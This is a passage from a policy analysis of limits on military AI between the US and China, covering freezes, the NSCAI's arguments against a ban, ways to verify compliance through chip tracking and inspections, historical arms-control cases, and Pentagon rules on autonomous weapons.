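Even a ceasefire that nobody broke could lead to war if it froze a balance of forces that favored attack. Suppose, as before, that attacking Taiwan is worthwhile for China whenever its chance of success is above 50 percent, and that its chance is 55 percent today but would fall to 40 percent by 2033 because of Taiwan's planned drones. A freeze signed now would keep the chance at 55 percent, so China would still have a reason to attack.

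A freeze can also leave the weaker side with a grievance. The Washington naval treaty of 1922 allowed Japan three tons of battleship for every five allowed to Britain and the United States each. The treaty stopped an expensive arms race, but many Japanese officers resented the ratio, and in 1934 Japan gave notice that it would leave. Japan's ambitions in China had other causes, so the ratio only partly explains the war that followed.

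However, a freeze that both sides trust removes one of the main motives for preventive war, the fear of becoming weaker. A freeze is therefore most useful when current forces deter both sides but one of them fears the future, and most dangerous when an attack already looks promising.

Different countries lead in different areas of AI. The United States would benefit from a freeze on models, where it leads, and China would benefit from a freeze on combat drones, where American officials have judged that it leads. The two governments might each accept one freeze in exchange for the other. Taiwan would want a say in the drone freeze because it would be affected by it.

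### The 2021 commission's case against a ban

The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), which Congress created in 2018, made the fullest official argument against limits on autonomous weapons. Eric Schmidt chaired it, and Robert Work, a former Pentagon official, was vice chair. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Risks Associated with AI-Enabled Warfare*, a chapter of its March 2021 final report, rejects a global ban for several reasons.

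The commission first argued that it would be hard to define what a ban covered. States had discussed autonomous weapons at the UN since 2014 without agreeing on a definition. American weapons had used some autonomous functions for more than 80 years, so a clear definition might also cover weapons that the United States already relied on. Even with a definition, nobody could check compliance. Inspectors would need to see the code inside a weapon at short notice, and no state would allow that because the code would reveal how to defeat the weapon.

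The commission expected any Russian or Chinese promises to be "empty ones". A ban would then mostly put pressure on countries that obey international law. It could also divide American allies, and those that signed would find it harder to fight alongside American forces if the United States hadn't signed.

The commission was nevertheless open to rules for particular types of weapon if states could verify compliance, and it wanted the Pentagon and the Department of Energy to develop ways to do this. It also wanted Russia and China to join the United States in declaring that only humans would authorize the use of nuclear weapons. NSCAI admitted that nobody could verify this pledge but thought it could still make the world safer.

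The cheating condition explains this apparent inconsistency. Biden and Xi affirmed in 2024 that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. A state gains little by secretly letting a computer launch its missiles, because the computer might start a nuclear war by mistake. When *G*, the gain from cheating, is close to zero, a promise can last even if cheating would almost certainly go undetected. The commission's objection to a ban on autonomous weapons is therefore strongest when such weapons give their owner a large advantage.

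Campaigners attacked the commission's priorities. Mary Wareham, who coordinated the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, responded to a draft by saying that a focus on competing with Russia and China "only serves to encourage arms races" (Dastin and Dave, 2021, *U.S. commission cites 'moral imperative' to explore AI weapons*). The campaign's spokesman, Noel Sharkey, called the final report "shocking and frightening" and predicted grave violations of international law (BBC, *Biden urged to back AI weapons to counter China and Russia threats*). East Asia Forum (2021) published an appeal to Biden to reject the commission's advice and find a new way to keep human judgment in war. None of these replies addresses the argument about verification. An article in Just Security came closer to identifying a weakness in the commission's case. The commission opposed a treaty partly because it thought rivals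 wouldn't keep it, but it also worried about how rivals might interpret existing law. Negotiating a treaty would be one way to make them state their interpretations.

### Open and closed societies

The commission's claim that a ban would mostly restrain law-abiding countries also applies to a ceasefire. Schelling thought that only the fear of a whistle-blower could make hiding plutonium risky. An American laboratory that broke a freeze would have to trust hundreds of engineers to keep quiet, in a country with a free press and an inquisitive Congress. A Chinese laboratory would have less to fear. If outsiders would catch an American violation 90 percent of the time and a Chinese one 50 percent of the time, and either country would gain 100 points by cheating undetected and lose 50 if caught, the United States would keep the agreement and China would break it.

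This difference already exists without a treaty, however. Engineers and companies in open societies refuse some military work, as Anthropic did when it would not drop its restriction on autonomous weapons. Stuart Russell, an AI researcher at Berkeley and the best-known scientific supporter of a ban, thinks a ban would ease the problem. He said in Breaking Defense's *Should We Ban 'Killer Robots'?* that Google engineers might have objected much less to Project Maven, a Pentagon AI programme, if they had been sure their work would never be used in autonomous weapons. Biologists, he said, could work on defences against germ warfare without that worry because a treaty forbade the weapons.

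Russell's example also supports the other side of the argument. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and violated it on a huge scale, as Breaking Defense noted, and the convention has no inspectors. A ban on AI weapons could make American engineers more willing to help their own armed forces, but it could also leave China freer to cheat. Which effect would be larger depends mostly on whether the ban included inspections.

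### Renouncing the weapon and refusing the treaty

Russell made his best argument against the American position in March 2019, two years before the commission's final report. At the time, the United States opposed talks on a treaty and also said it was not developing lethal autonomous weapons. "This amounts to military suicide," Russell told Breaking Defense. A country that won't build a weapon has every reason to want a treaty that stops its rivals from building it. If it refuses the treaty, its rivals can build the weapon openly.

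A rival that builds the weapon during a ceasefire risks losing *L*, but under unilateral American restraint it breaks no promise by building and so gets *G* for certain. The commission's reasons for distrusting a treaty are therefore a reason for the United States to build the weapon, rather than to hold back without a treaty.

The commission could have answered that the United States had never renounced lethal autonomous weapons. The Pentagon's rule allowed them if their design left room for "appropriate levels of human judgment" and senior officials approved the weapon before its development and again before its use. Russell told a UK Parliament committee that the British government's promise never to develop autonomous weapons defined them so narrowly that it ruled out only "weapons that may never exist". A state that makes such a promise is not committing military suicide, but it is misleading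 anyone who takes the promise at face value.

Work had given another answer in a 2015 speech, when he said that American teams of people and machines would beat Russia or China if either relied on automation alone. If he was right, the United States loses nothing by restraint, but a rival would also gain little by cheating on a ban, and the commission he later helped lead had less reason to fear empty promises. If he was wrong, rivals have a strong motive to cheat, and the United States cannot safely give up these weapons alone.

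Hegseth's plan for an Autonomous Warfare Command has largely ended the policy that Russell criticized. The understanding between Trump and Xi on human control could bring the problem back if American forces kept a person in every military decision while their government refused to put the rule in a treaty. China could then ignore the rule without breaking any law.

### States outside the deal

An agreement between Washington and Beijing would not bind anyone else. *Banning Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, Russell's essay in *Issues in Science and Technology*, cites a 2021 UN report that Turkish-made Kargu drones hunted retreating fighters in Libya in 2020. Whether the drones chose their own targets is disputed, but a middle-sized power built them and someone sent them to Libya in violation of a UN arms embargo. NSCAI expected makeshift autonomous weapons, built mostly from commercial parts, to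 be especially hard to control.

Russell sees this spread as a reason for a ban. He thinks factories could eventually turn out lethal quadcopters smaller than a tin of shoe polish, and that one shipping container could hold a million of them. Weapons that cheap would let small states and terrorists kill on a scale that only great powers can now, so the countries with the strongest armies have the most to lose. He compares these weapons to biological weapons, which President Nixon gave up unilaterally in 1969 because he had become convinced they would make the United States less safe. Nixon's decision shows that unilateral restraint can make sense when a weapon would help a country's enemies more than the country itself.

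Robert Trager, who works on AI governance, draws a different conclusion from the danger that autonomous weapons will spread. In *Deliberating Autonomous Weapons*, he proposes non-proliferation instead of a ban, arguing that major powers do not agree to give up militarily important technology. These powers would keep their autonomous weapons and stop others from getting them. This would avoid most of the arguments over a ceasefire between the United States and China, because neither would have to stop. But the states left out would resent it, as many non-nuclear states resent the similar bargain in the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The spread would also be harder to prevent than that of nuclear weapons, because code and quadcopter parts are easier to pass on than plutonium.

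At a private meeting in late 2019, supporters and opponents of a ban discussed a narrower limit, a minimum weight for autonomous weapons. It was modelled on the St Petersburg Declaration of 1868, which banned exploding projectiles lighter than 400 grams. The limit would rule out swarms of tiny drones that hunt people but let the major powers keep their autonomous submarines, tanks and fighter aircraft. Paul Scharre told Breaking Defense that limits on small drones were more feasible than limits on autonomy in general, since nobody could hide the production of millions of them. Russell considers a size limit better than nothing but would prefer a full ban, because accepting a size limit means conceding that machines may decide whom to kill, and because manufacturers would keep pressing to make the permitted weapons smaller.

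### Lost defences and displaced rivalry

Autonomous weapons can also protect people. When dozens of missiles approach a ship, a sailor can't approve each shot in time. The US Navy's Aegis system can already fire at them automatically. Russell's ban would not cover it, because it targets missiles, not people.

Taiwan's case is harder because its drones would attack troopships carrying thousands of soldiers while China jammed the drones' links to their pilots. A ban on machines that kill without a person approving each attack would rule out the drones most useful there. China would lose its autonomous weapons too, but it has other ways to win, while Taiwan has few other cheap ways to stop an invasion. One answer would be to exempt attacks on warships at sea. NSCAI thought that weapons needed human approval less often in predictable places with few people, such as under water, than in cities.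 Such an exemption would preserve much of Taiwan's defence, though China's navy could use it too.

A state that has to give up one weapon may turn to a worse one. The classic case is the defense of West Berlin. The Soviet Union and its allies had far larger armies around the city than the West could send, so American planners kept returning to nuclear threats that, as Gavin explains, were hard to believe and would have been terrifying to carry out. If a ceasefire took cheap drones from Taiwan, the United States might rely more on attacks against bases in mainland China, or on its nuclear arsenal. NSCAI saw the same danger, on a smaller scale, in requiring human approval for every step of an attack, because commanders might use unguided weapons instead and kill more civilians.

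How much of the rivalry would move elsewhere depends on whether one side stops or both do. A state that gives up AI weapons alone has to make up the whole difference with something else, because its enemy still has them. Under a ceasefire both sides give them up, so the gap is smaller, though it doesn't disappear if one side needed them more. The money saved on AI weapons might also go to something harmless, such as concrete shelters for aircraft. China has been expanding its nuclear arsenal for years without any ceasefire in AI, so a race in one kind of weapon clearly does not prevent a race in another.

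### False security

A ceasefire could also lead a government to believe it was safe when it wasn't. Legislators might cut the defence budget and skilled engineers might leave for other work, while the rival kept developing military AI in secret. Scharre told Breaking Defense that even if inspectors saw a weapon's code, its owner could upgrade the software "as soon as the inspectors leave", so passing an inspection would be weak evidence of later compliance.

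A cautious government would guard against cheating, perhaps by watching its rival with its own spies and satellites and keeping a laboratory ready to restart. But a laboratory that lets the United States respond quickly if China breaks out of the ceasefire would also let the United States break out quickly itself, and China could not know which purpose it served. Without such reserves, a country that cheats gains more, but if both sides keep one on alert, each has reason to fear that the other will move first, as Schelling described. The least bad reserve is probably one that takes a known time to bring into use and that outsiders can see starting up, such as a store of uninstalled chips. It would protect a country against a slow breakout, but not against one that takes only weeks.

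### The more decisive the technology

Supporters and critics of a ceasefire both tend to say that AI will decide who wins wars, and this claim causes trouble for both. The table keeps the loss from being caught at 50, the chance of noticing a violation at 20 percent a month, and the response time at six months, and changes only the gain.

| Gain from an undetected breakout | Detection chance needed | Months needed to reach it | Breakout must take longer than |
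|---|---|---|---|
| 10 (a small edge) | 17% | 1 | 7 months |
| 100 (a useful lead) | 67% | 5 | 11 months |
| 900 (close to decisive) | 95% | 14 | 20 months |

Some people want a halt because AI could soon let one country dominate the world, and others want superiority for the same reason. In that case, shown in the bottom row, a ceasefire is hardest to keep, and a country seeking superiority faces a rival with the strongest motive for sabotage or preventive war. If AI is only a useful addition to existing forces, as in the top row, a ceasefire would be fairly easy to keep, but the race would also be less dangerous and a halt less necessary.

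Supporters of a ceasefire can reply that the loss from being caught could be much higher than 50. If two governments believe that an unrestrained race could end in nuclear war, or in machines that nobody controls, the collapse of the ceasefire would be a terrible loss even to the one that caused it. If *L* rises from 50 to 900, the detection chance needed in the bottom row falls from 95 percent to 50 percent. A government that fears losing control of its own system would gain less by building it in secret, so *G* would fall too.

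But this works only if the leaders on both sides believe in the danger. Trump's remark that "whoever wins SI wins" describes a very large *G* but doesn't mention what the winner might lose. If Xi privately agrees, inspectors would have to catch nearly every violation early.

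## Could compliance with limits on military AI be checked?

How much cheating inspectors can catch depends on what governments will show them. An inspection thorough enough to prove that a drone can't choose its own targets would also reveal to a rival how to defeat it. The training of very large models is easier to check because it takes thousands of specialized chips, in buildings that usually hold few military secrets. However, engineers haven't yet built some of the tools needed to check it.

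### The trade-off between transparency and security

Two rivals could save a great deal of money by agreeing to the balance of forces that an arms race would produce anyway, but they seldom do. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that states refuse to open their bases and factories to inspectors because inspectors looking for forbidden weapons also learn about the permitted ones and how to attack them. They think the usual explanation, that each rival fears the other would cheat in secret, is incomplete because a state could end that fear by allowing inspections.

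In their model, one state may arm in secret while the other watches for signs of it. The *transparency requirement* is that the watching state must be likely enough to notice cheating. Let λ be the chance that secret arming succeeds within a given period, and τ the chance that the watching state notices an attempt that hasn't yet succeeded. Let *k* be the cost of the attempt, *G* the gain from the new weapons and *R* the reward for complying, which stops once the cheating comes to light. Leaving out the model's discount on later periods, the first state complies when

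[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × *R* ≥ λ*G* − *k*

The left side is what the first state expects to lose by cheating, since the watching state finds out either when the weapons are ready or when it notices the attempt. If *G* is 100, *R* is 20, *k* is 2 and λ is 10 percent, the watching state needs at least a 33 percent chance of noticing. If the first state can arm twice as fast, so that λ is 20 percent, the required chance rises to 88 percent. The detection threshold in the previous section left out this effect of speed, which matters for software that an army can install overnight.

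The *security requirement* sets a ceiling on inspection. Suppose that keeping the agreement is worth 50 to the watching state and attacking is worth 30 + 40τ, where τ is the level of inspection. Once τ passes 50 percent, attacking is worth more. In the slow case, any level of inspection between 33 and 50 percent gives both sides a reason to keep the agreement. In the fast case, no deal is possible because the floor of 88 percent is above the ceiling of 50.

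In the model, a deal would always be possible if inspections exposed no other secrets, however tempting the weapon. Inspectors could then see everything, so a state that cheated would be no better off than if it had armed openly without an agreement. Whether a deal is possible can therefore depend more on what else inspectors would see than on how dangerous the weapon is.

Iraq is the clearest of Coe and Vaynman's cases. Saddam Hussein had suspended his weapons programmes by 1996, but he kept obstructing inspections, and the United States invaded in 2003 largely because it believed the programmes continued. The sites he protected most were his palaces and the office that handled his personal security, which had also been responsible for hiding the weapons programmes. He had reason to fear inspections, because the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams and reportedly used their visits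 to coordinate with people plotting a coup. Between the world wars, Britain's navy chiefs similarly opposed inspections because some stocks of war material had fallen dangerously low and they didn't want other countries to know.

Leaders may also cite secrecy when they don't want a deal. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* argues that both sides must be open to an agreement in principle before anyone can seriously consider how to enforce it. Better inspections alone would not have persuaded the United States to accept binding rules on autonomous weapons in Geneva.

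### Weapons that resemble civilian technology

The trade-off is worse for some technologies than for others. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) compared 24 technologies by two properties. *Distinguishability* is how easily an outsider can tell military from civilian use. A battleship is easy to tell from a freighter, but a plant that enriches uranium for power stations can also enrich it for bombs. *Integration* is how widely the armed forces and the economy use the technology. Inspectors need to see more of a technology when its military and civilian uses are hard to distinguish, and they learn more unrelated secrets when it is highly integrated.

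| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to tell apart** | Long-range missiles since about 1970: limits with few obstacles to checking | Warships: limits that states check with spies or restricted inspections |
| **Hard to tell apart** | Nuclear material: limits with intrusive inspections | Drones, cyber weapons, satellites since about 1970: almost no limits |

Vaynman and Volpe call the bottom right corner a "dead zone". Anti-satellite weapons fell into it in the 1970s, when spacecraft became able to dock with satellites and so could repair or wreck them. During talks on a ban, Soviet negotiators repeatedly asked to include the American Space Shuttle, and the Americans couldn't find an acceptable way to prove that it was harmless. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that inspections could reveal too much about other American satellites.

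They expect AI to fall into the same corner and call the obstacles to controlling it insurmountable. They didn't test this prediction, and their data exclude technologies that only improve other weapons, as much of military AI does. Their historical account also shows that a technology can become easier to check. In 1964 American intelligence struggled to tell Soviet missiles from space rockets, because both used the same boosters and launch sites. By the early 1970s the missiles were in silos and the space rockets weren't, and the superpowers agreed on limits without inspections. "AI" also covers things as different as a switch inside a drone and a data centre the size of a factory.

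### Autonomous weapons, military models and nuclear command

The difference between a drone that waits for permission to attack and one that doesn't may be "a few lines of code or a switch", according to *Toward a Ban on Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, a Communications of the ACM article by a supporter of a ban. As Scharre warned, the owner could change that code after inspectors leave. The bans on landmines and blinding lasers have no inspectors and depend on outsiders such as the Red Cross to expose violations. Those outsiders can point to a mine or a blinded soldier as evidence, but a drone strike leaves the same wreckage whether a person or a program chose the target.

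In 2013 Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann proposed a partial solution. Each state would keep a sealed record of every attack, including the operator's order, with a digital fingerprint that would expose any later change. A state accused of a violation would open only the record of that attack. This would reveal few other secrets, so the proposal does well on the security requirement. It does less well on transparency, because an army could forge the order before sealing the record. Even an honest record would not show that a drone had no autonomous mode in reserve for a larger war, which is what a Chinese admiral would most want to know about Taiwan's drones.

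Vaynman and Volpe suggest limiting what states do instead of what they own. Two navies might agree, for instance, to keep drone swarms a certain distance from each other's ships, and each could check this with its own radar. But one side may notice the other's violation only after the damage is done.

A model that armed forces already use is also hard to inspect, because it is a file they can copy. They could show inspectors one version and use another in war. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, point out that nuclear inspectors rely on physical measurements that trained experts can confirm independently. No comparable measurement shows what harm an AI system might do. Researchers are trying to infer this from the inner workings of models, but their methods don't yet give results that all experts would accept. Full access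 to a targeting model would also let an inspector look for camouflage that fools it.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) examines ways to test a model without revealing it. These methods are for computing that uses thousands of chips for months, but the targeting software in a missile battery may need only one chip.

The trade-off between verification and security is most severe for rules on nuclear command. According to Fujimoto and Benz, the Pentagon's 2022 plan for linking its forces includes nuclear command and communications, and uses AI to organize and analyse incoming information. A president might therefore keep the final decision, as Biden and Xi agreed in 2024, but base it on a warning put together by software. To find out how much the decision depended on the software, a foreign inspector would have to examine one of the country's most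 secret networks, and might learn how to disable it. A country could therefore safely allow almost no inspection, but almost none is needed, since a state has so little to gain by breaking the 2024 pledge.

### Checking large-scale AI computing

Large training runs are a better candidate for inspection. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Several treat advanced chips as a scarce material that a state must have, much as arms control treats uranium and plutonium. Private companies own most of these chips, and Coe and Vaynman expect inspections of civilian sites to expose fewer military secrets than inspections of bases. That advantage shrinks if a data centre is also used for classified work.

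Inspectors would need to know where the chips are and what they are doing. No single method shows both.

| Method | What it could detect | How a state could evade it | Does it work today? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip records | New chips that disappear between the factory and the data centre | Smuggling, front companies, chips bought before the records began | Proposed; no international register exists |
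| Data-centre inspection | Forbidden training at a declared site | False records, training disguised as permitted work | Visits are possible; the best technical checks are still in development |
| Power use and satellites | Large undeclared sites | Small, scattered or disguised sites | Yes, for large sites |
| Hardware that reports or limits use | What each chip has computed | Tampering, hidden flaws in the design, older chips | Mostly proposed; existing chip security is too weak |

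Chip records would be practical because few companies can make advanced AI chips. TSMC in Taiwan makes nearly all the advanced processors, three companies make the fast memory they need, and only ASML in the Netherlands makes the machines that print the finest circuits. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) concludes that inspectors could follow each new chip from the factory to its data centre. If tracking failed, governments could halt production.

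Chips already sold are a bigger problem. Koopmanschap and Barten cite Epoch AI's count of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide. Epoch traced 15.7 million of these to the companies that own them. Of the rest, about 1.1 million are in China, and 3.4 million belong to a mix of smaller companies and unknown owners. Tracking would also require China to consent to inspections of its chip factories, which will matter more if Beijing keeps steering buyers towards domestic suppliers.

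At a declared data centre, inspectors would have to learn what the chips were computing without taking the company's model. The company could record its training run, and a small cluster of computers that both sides trusted could rerun randomly chosen parts to see if the results matched. Power meters would then show whether the declared work accounted for all the computing. If the meters suggested that 10,000 chips were busy and the declared work needed only 8,000, the company would have to explain the other 2,000.

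A draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), would also let inspectors slow the connections between chips. Training a large model usually requires much more traffic between chips than answering users' questions does, so slower connections would prevent training while still letting the chips answer questions. The owner would have to switch off any chips whose use nobody could verify. Switching chips off is the most reliable check, but the owner's customers could no longer use them.

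Satellites can find large data centres mainly by their cooling equipment. Koopmanschap and Barten report that satellites reliably detect those above 10 megawatts, enough power for about 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, and may miss smaller ones. An H100 can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second. At 40 percent of that speed, 10,000 of them would do about 3.5 × 10²⁵ operations in 100 days, somewhat more than Epoch AI's estimate for training GPT-4. Satellites could therefore miss a site able to train a model like the best of 2023, but probably not one large enough to train a model that competes with today's best.

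Satellite searches for secret sites are still a poor substitute for knowing where the chips are, and *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) recommends tracking the chips instead. The data centres Epoch AI has located hold only 15 percent of the world's frontier AI chips. It looked only for large sites and used public information, so intelligence agencies could surely find more.

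The most ambitious proposal is to build verification into the hardware. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) describes a second processor, sealed in a tamper-proof case with the AI chip, that would report what the chip had done or block forbidden work. Two hostile countries could each supply a version of this processor, and the device would lock if the two processors disagreed. Each country would then have to trust only its own processor and the case around both.

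Inspectors would also have to check that factories built the devices correctly. Aarne and Petrie suggest taking apart one device in every thousand. If a state slipped in 1,000 altered devices, the chance that inspectors would pick at least one of them is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or 63 percent. For 3,000 devices it is 95 percent. Sampling is therefore better at catching a large fraud, such as secretly training a new model, than a small one. A spy might need to alter only one device to steal an existing model.

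Baker and colleagues found plausible answers to every technical problem they identified, but they expect that determined states could bypass the hardware until engineers have done much more work. Governments could start sooner with methods that rely on people, such as protecting whistleblowers, interviewing engineers and using their own spies. Nobody knows how well these methods would work, because that depends on how many people share the secret and how loyal they are.

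Checking compliance gets harder as training becomes more efficient. If the computing needed for a dangerous model halved every year, a run that takes 100,000 chips today would take about 10,000 in a little over three years, and satellites might no longer find the site. Koopmanschap and Barten expect searches for hidden chips to fail before monitoring of known chips does, and they found that eight existing proposals focused more on the monitoring. Even a perfect system would miss most military AI, because an army can train ship-recognition software on far fewer chips than these methods are designed to monitor.

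### The Soviet biological weapons programme

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 is the standard example of a ban that failed to stop a determined cheat. It has no inspectors, because the same equipment can make vaccines and weapons. The Soviet Union was one of its three official sponsors, yet around the time the convention took effect in 1975, it was expanding its secret weapons programme behind an apparently civilian organization called Biopreparat. Tens of thousands of people eventually worked in the programme on plague, smallpox, anthrax and other diseases.

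In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed infected meat. American officials suspected the truth and said so publicly in 1980, but they couldn't prove it, and some Western scientists accepted the Soviet story. The West learned the scale of the Soviet biological weapons programme only in 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of its institutes, defected to Britain. Russian president Boris Yeltsin admitted to the programme in 1992. Iraq also hid most of its biological programme from inspectors until Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected in 1995.

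The treaty on intermediate-range missiles that Reagan and Gorbachev signed in 1987 shows what inspection can achieve. American negotiators first wanted the right to inspect any missile site at any time, but realized they couldn't accept Soviet inspectors on the same terms. The final treaty allowed permanent monitoring of one missile factory in each country.

According to Fujimoto and Benz, the Soviet Union's banned SS-20 missile looked the same from outside as its permitted SS-25. Inspectors told them apart with a detector that measured neutrons from their warheads and revealed little else. The American and Soviet governments both knew that the Soviet Union could still hide some missiles, but together they destroyed almost 2,700. Inspections ended in 2001, as the treaty specified. Russia later developed a banned missile. The United States detected it through its own intelligence and withdrew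 from the treaty in 2019.

Autonomous drones and military models are closer to biological weapons, because a forbidden version can be hidden inside a permitted one and the violation may stay secret until someone reveals it. Large training runs have more in common with missiles, because they need large, expensive hardware that comes from a few factories. But AI inspectors have no equivalent of the neutron detector. A chip doing forbidden training looks the same as one doing permitted work, and methods for telling them apart by their power use or connections are still unproven.

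### Is an imperfectly checked limit worthless?

In Coe and Vaynman's model, inspections never have to be perfect, because a state that is better off with the agreement has something to lose by cheating. Opponents of limits on AI often argue instead that an agreement is worthless if inspectors can't catch every violation. The naval treaties of the 1920s and 1930s had no inspectors. British officials accepted that a rival might build ships slightly above the permitted tonnage without anyone noticing, but they didn't think this mattered, because a secret battleship would take years to build and spies would see it.

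A violation also matters less when the agreement allows more, as with Schelling's hidden warheads. If two countries may each use up to 100,000 chips for training, one that hides another 10,000 increases its total by a tenth. If they have agreed to stop training altogether, the same 10,000 chips could give it the only new model. A cap on large training runs would therefore need less strict inspection than a complete halt, although it would do less to slow AI.

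Some agreements can last with almost no inspection because cheating brings little gain or because both sides fear the weapon. Few armies had much use for blinding lasers, for example, when states banned them in 1995. Both reasons apply to the pledge to keep nuclear command under human control, but neither applies to autonomous drones, because armies expect to win battles with them.

Sceptics reply that governments often fail to act when they detect cheating. A paper from the National Institute for Public Policy (2026) argues that Washington avoids confronting violations to protect the negotiations, and keeps observing agreements long after its opponents have stopped. The Soviet biological weapons programme supports this, because the United States accused Moscow of a violation in 1980 and remained in the Biological Weapons Convention. But it lost little by staying, since Nixon had given up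 biological weapons before the convention existed and the United States still had nuclear weapons to deter an attack.

The harm from undetected cheating therefore depends largely on what the honest side gives up. If Taiwan gave up autonomous drones under a ban that nobody could check, and China secretly kept its own, Taiwan could lose a war. If either the United States or China secretly broke their promise to keep humans in charge of nuclear weapons, the other would lose almost nothing. An accidental war would become more likely, but that danger would exist without the promise too.

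## How do security planners weigh ethical restraint against deterrence?

Armed forces accept some limits without requiring inspections or matching limits from rivals. For example, they may not starve a city's civilians into surrender, even if that would end a war sooner or the enemy has done it. Most supporters of AI superiority accept such rules. They object to rules that delay useful weapons, and in 2026 the American government has been loosening several such rules.

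### The rules on military AI

The law of armed conflict requires commanders to attack only military targets, to call off an attack that would harm civilians excessively relative to the military gain, and to take feasible precautions. The same rules apply to autonomous drones and rifles. A 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions also requires states to check whether international law would forbid a new weapon before they adopt it. The United States never ratified the protocol, but the Pentagon has required similar legal reviews since 1974.

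The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023, requires autonomous weapons to leave room for human judgment and to have senior approval, but it doesn't require a person to approve each attack. The Department of Defense described the senior review as "something more" than the tests that every weapon goes through. Some weapons, such as ship defences that a sailor supervises, are exempt from this review. An official quoted in ASDNews' *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (2023) called the revision "a clarification, not a major change".

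Nobody outside the Pentagon can say whether its senior review of autonomous weapons has ever stopped one. In March 2019, a spokesperson said that no weapon had yet needed the review, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023). By August 2023, an official would say only that the process had started and that the details were classified.

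In February 2020 the Pentagon adopted five principles for AI, which should be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. "Governable" means, among other things, that people can switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. NATO agreed on six similar principles in 2021, and Britain published five in 2022.

| Instrument | What it requires | What changed in 2025 and 2026 |
|---|---|---|
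| Law of armed conflict | Attack only military targets; avoid excessive civilian harm | The law is the same |
| Legal review of new weapons | Lawyers examine a weapon before forces adopt it | Faster reviews of counter-drone weapons |
| Directive 3000.09 | Human judgment over force; senior review of most autonomous weapons | Trump ordered a rewrite in June 2026 |
| The Pentagon's 2020 principles | Responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable AI | Hegseth ordered officials to bring all AI guidance into line with his strategy |
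| NATO and British principles | Similar aims, with more stress on explaining a system's results | American orders don't bind allies |

Legal restraint depends partly on the people who apply the law. In February 2025 Hegseth removed the top lawyers of the Army and the Air Force, saying that he didn't want roadblocks to the president's orders. In October 2026 he told officials to treat delay in approving counter-drone weapons as an operational risk. The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*, a reprint of the announcement, reports that lawyers should generally finish reviewing these weapons within 10 days of receiving the necessary information, and that an official who refuses a request must give written reasons. The policy does not authorize violations of law. Hegseth issued a corrected copy on 10 November (Vincent,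 2026, *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*). Fast review is easiest to justify for counter-drone weapons, because a base without them may be hit during the review.

In April 2026 the Pentagon quietly approved a new targeting doctrine that describes future "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", according to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report. At present a person initiates the action. The doctrine calls for "unambiguous ethical guidelines" to deal with the moral and legal dilemmas this raises, but doesn't supply them. The Pentagon told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that its AI does not select or strike targets on its own. That can be consistent with the doctrine, because the Pentagon was describing present systems rather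 than future ones.

Trump's memorandum of 5 June, NSPM-11, ordered the Pentagon to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days and review it every year, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* (2026). One aim, quoted by the Office of Senator Ruben Gallego, was to "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". A week later, Gallego (2026) asked Hegseth how he would protect American troops and allies if the rewrite shortened testing or weakened human judgment. The directive's 2023 version applies until a revision replaces it.

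There are good reasons to update the directive. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, finds that people can't agree on what "autonomous weapon" means. CSIS wants the definition to include the software that combines sensor data and chooses targets, as well as the drone that carries the explosive. If officials class such software as mere advice to commanders, it could shape thousands of attacks without a senior review. An update that widened the definition and shortened the reviews could therefore cover more systems than the present directive but review them less strictly.

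### A limit, a cost or a source of strength

Planners can treat ethical restraint as a limit that no advantage overrides. The Pentagon's *Law of War Manual* does this when it rules out military necessity as an excuse for breaking the law of war, so a planner who follows it doesn't weigh the benefits of an unlawful attack.

Security planners can also weigh ethical restraint against the advantage of going without it. The Department of War's January strategy takes this approach to everything the law leaves open. It tells officials to handle "risk tradeoffs" and other subjective questions "as if we were at war".

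Security planners can also expect restraint to make their forces stronger. Trust was the stated goal of the Pentagon's 2022 plan for responsible AI, because troops won't rely on a system that they think might attack them, and allies won't connect their own forces to it. Leon Panetta, a former head of the CIA, and other former security officials similarly argued to a federal court recently that the limits Anthropic places on military use of its models strengthen America's global edge in AI (Foretek, 2026, *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic*).

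A planner's view of safeguards matters when weighing the moral harm of competing against a lower chance of defeat, as in the first section. Suppose that competing with safeguards cuts the chance of defeat from 10 to 6 percent. A planner who sees safeguards only as a handicap might expect dropping them to cut it further, to 5 percent. One who sees them as a strength might expect dropping them to raise it to 7 percent, because crews would lose trust and allies would stay away. Exercises with allied troops could help settle this factual disagreement. A planner who regards a safeguard as a limit would keep it whichever estimate was right.

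People who favour restraint often prefer to defend it as a strength, since that argument appeals to generals. But the argument holds only while restraint is an advantage. If a rival's unrestrained swarms started winning battles, a planner who had kept a person in control only for the sake of trust would no longer have a reason to do so.

### The risks of delay and of imperfect alignment

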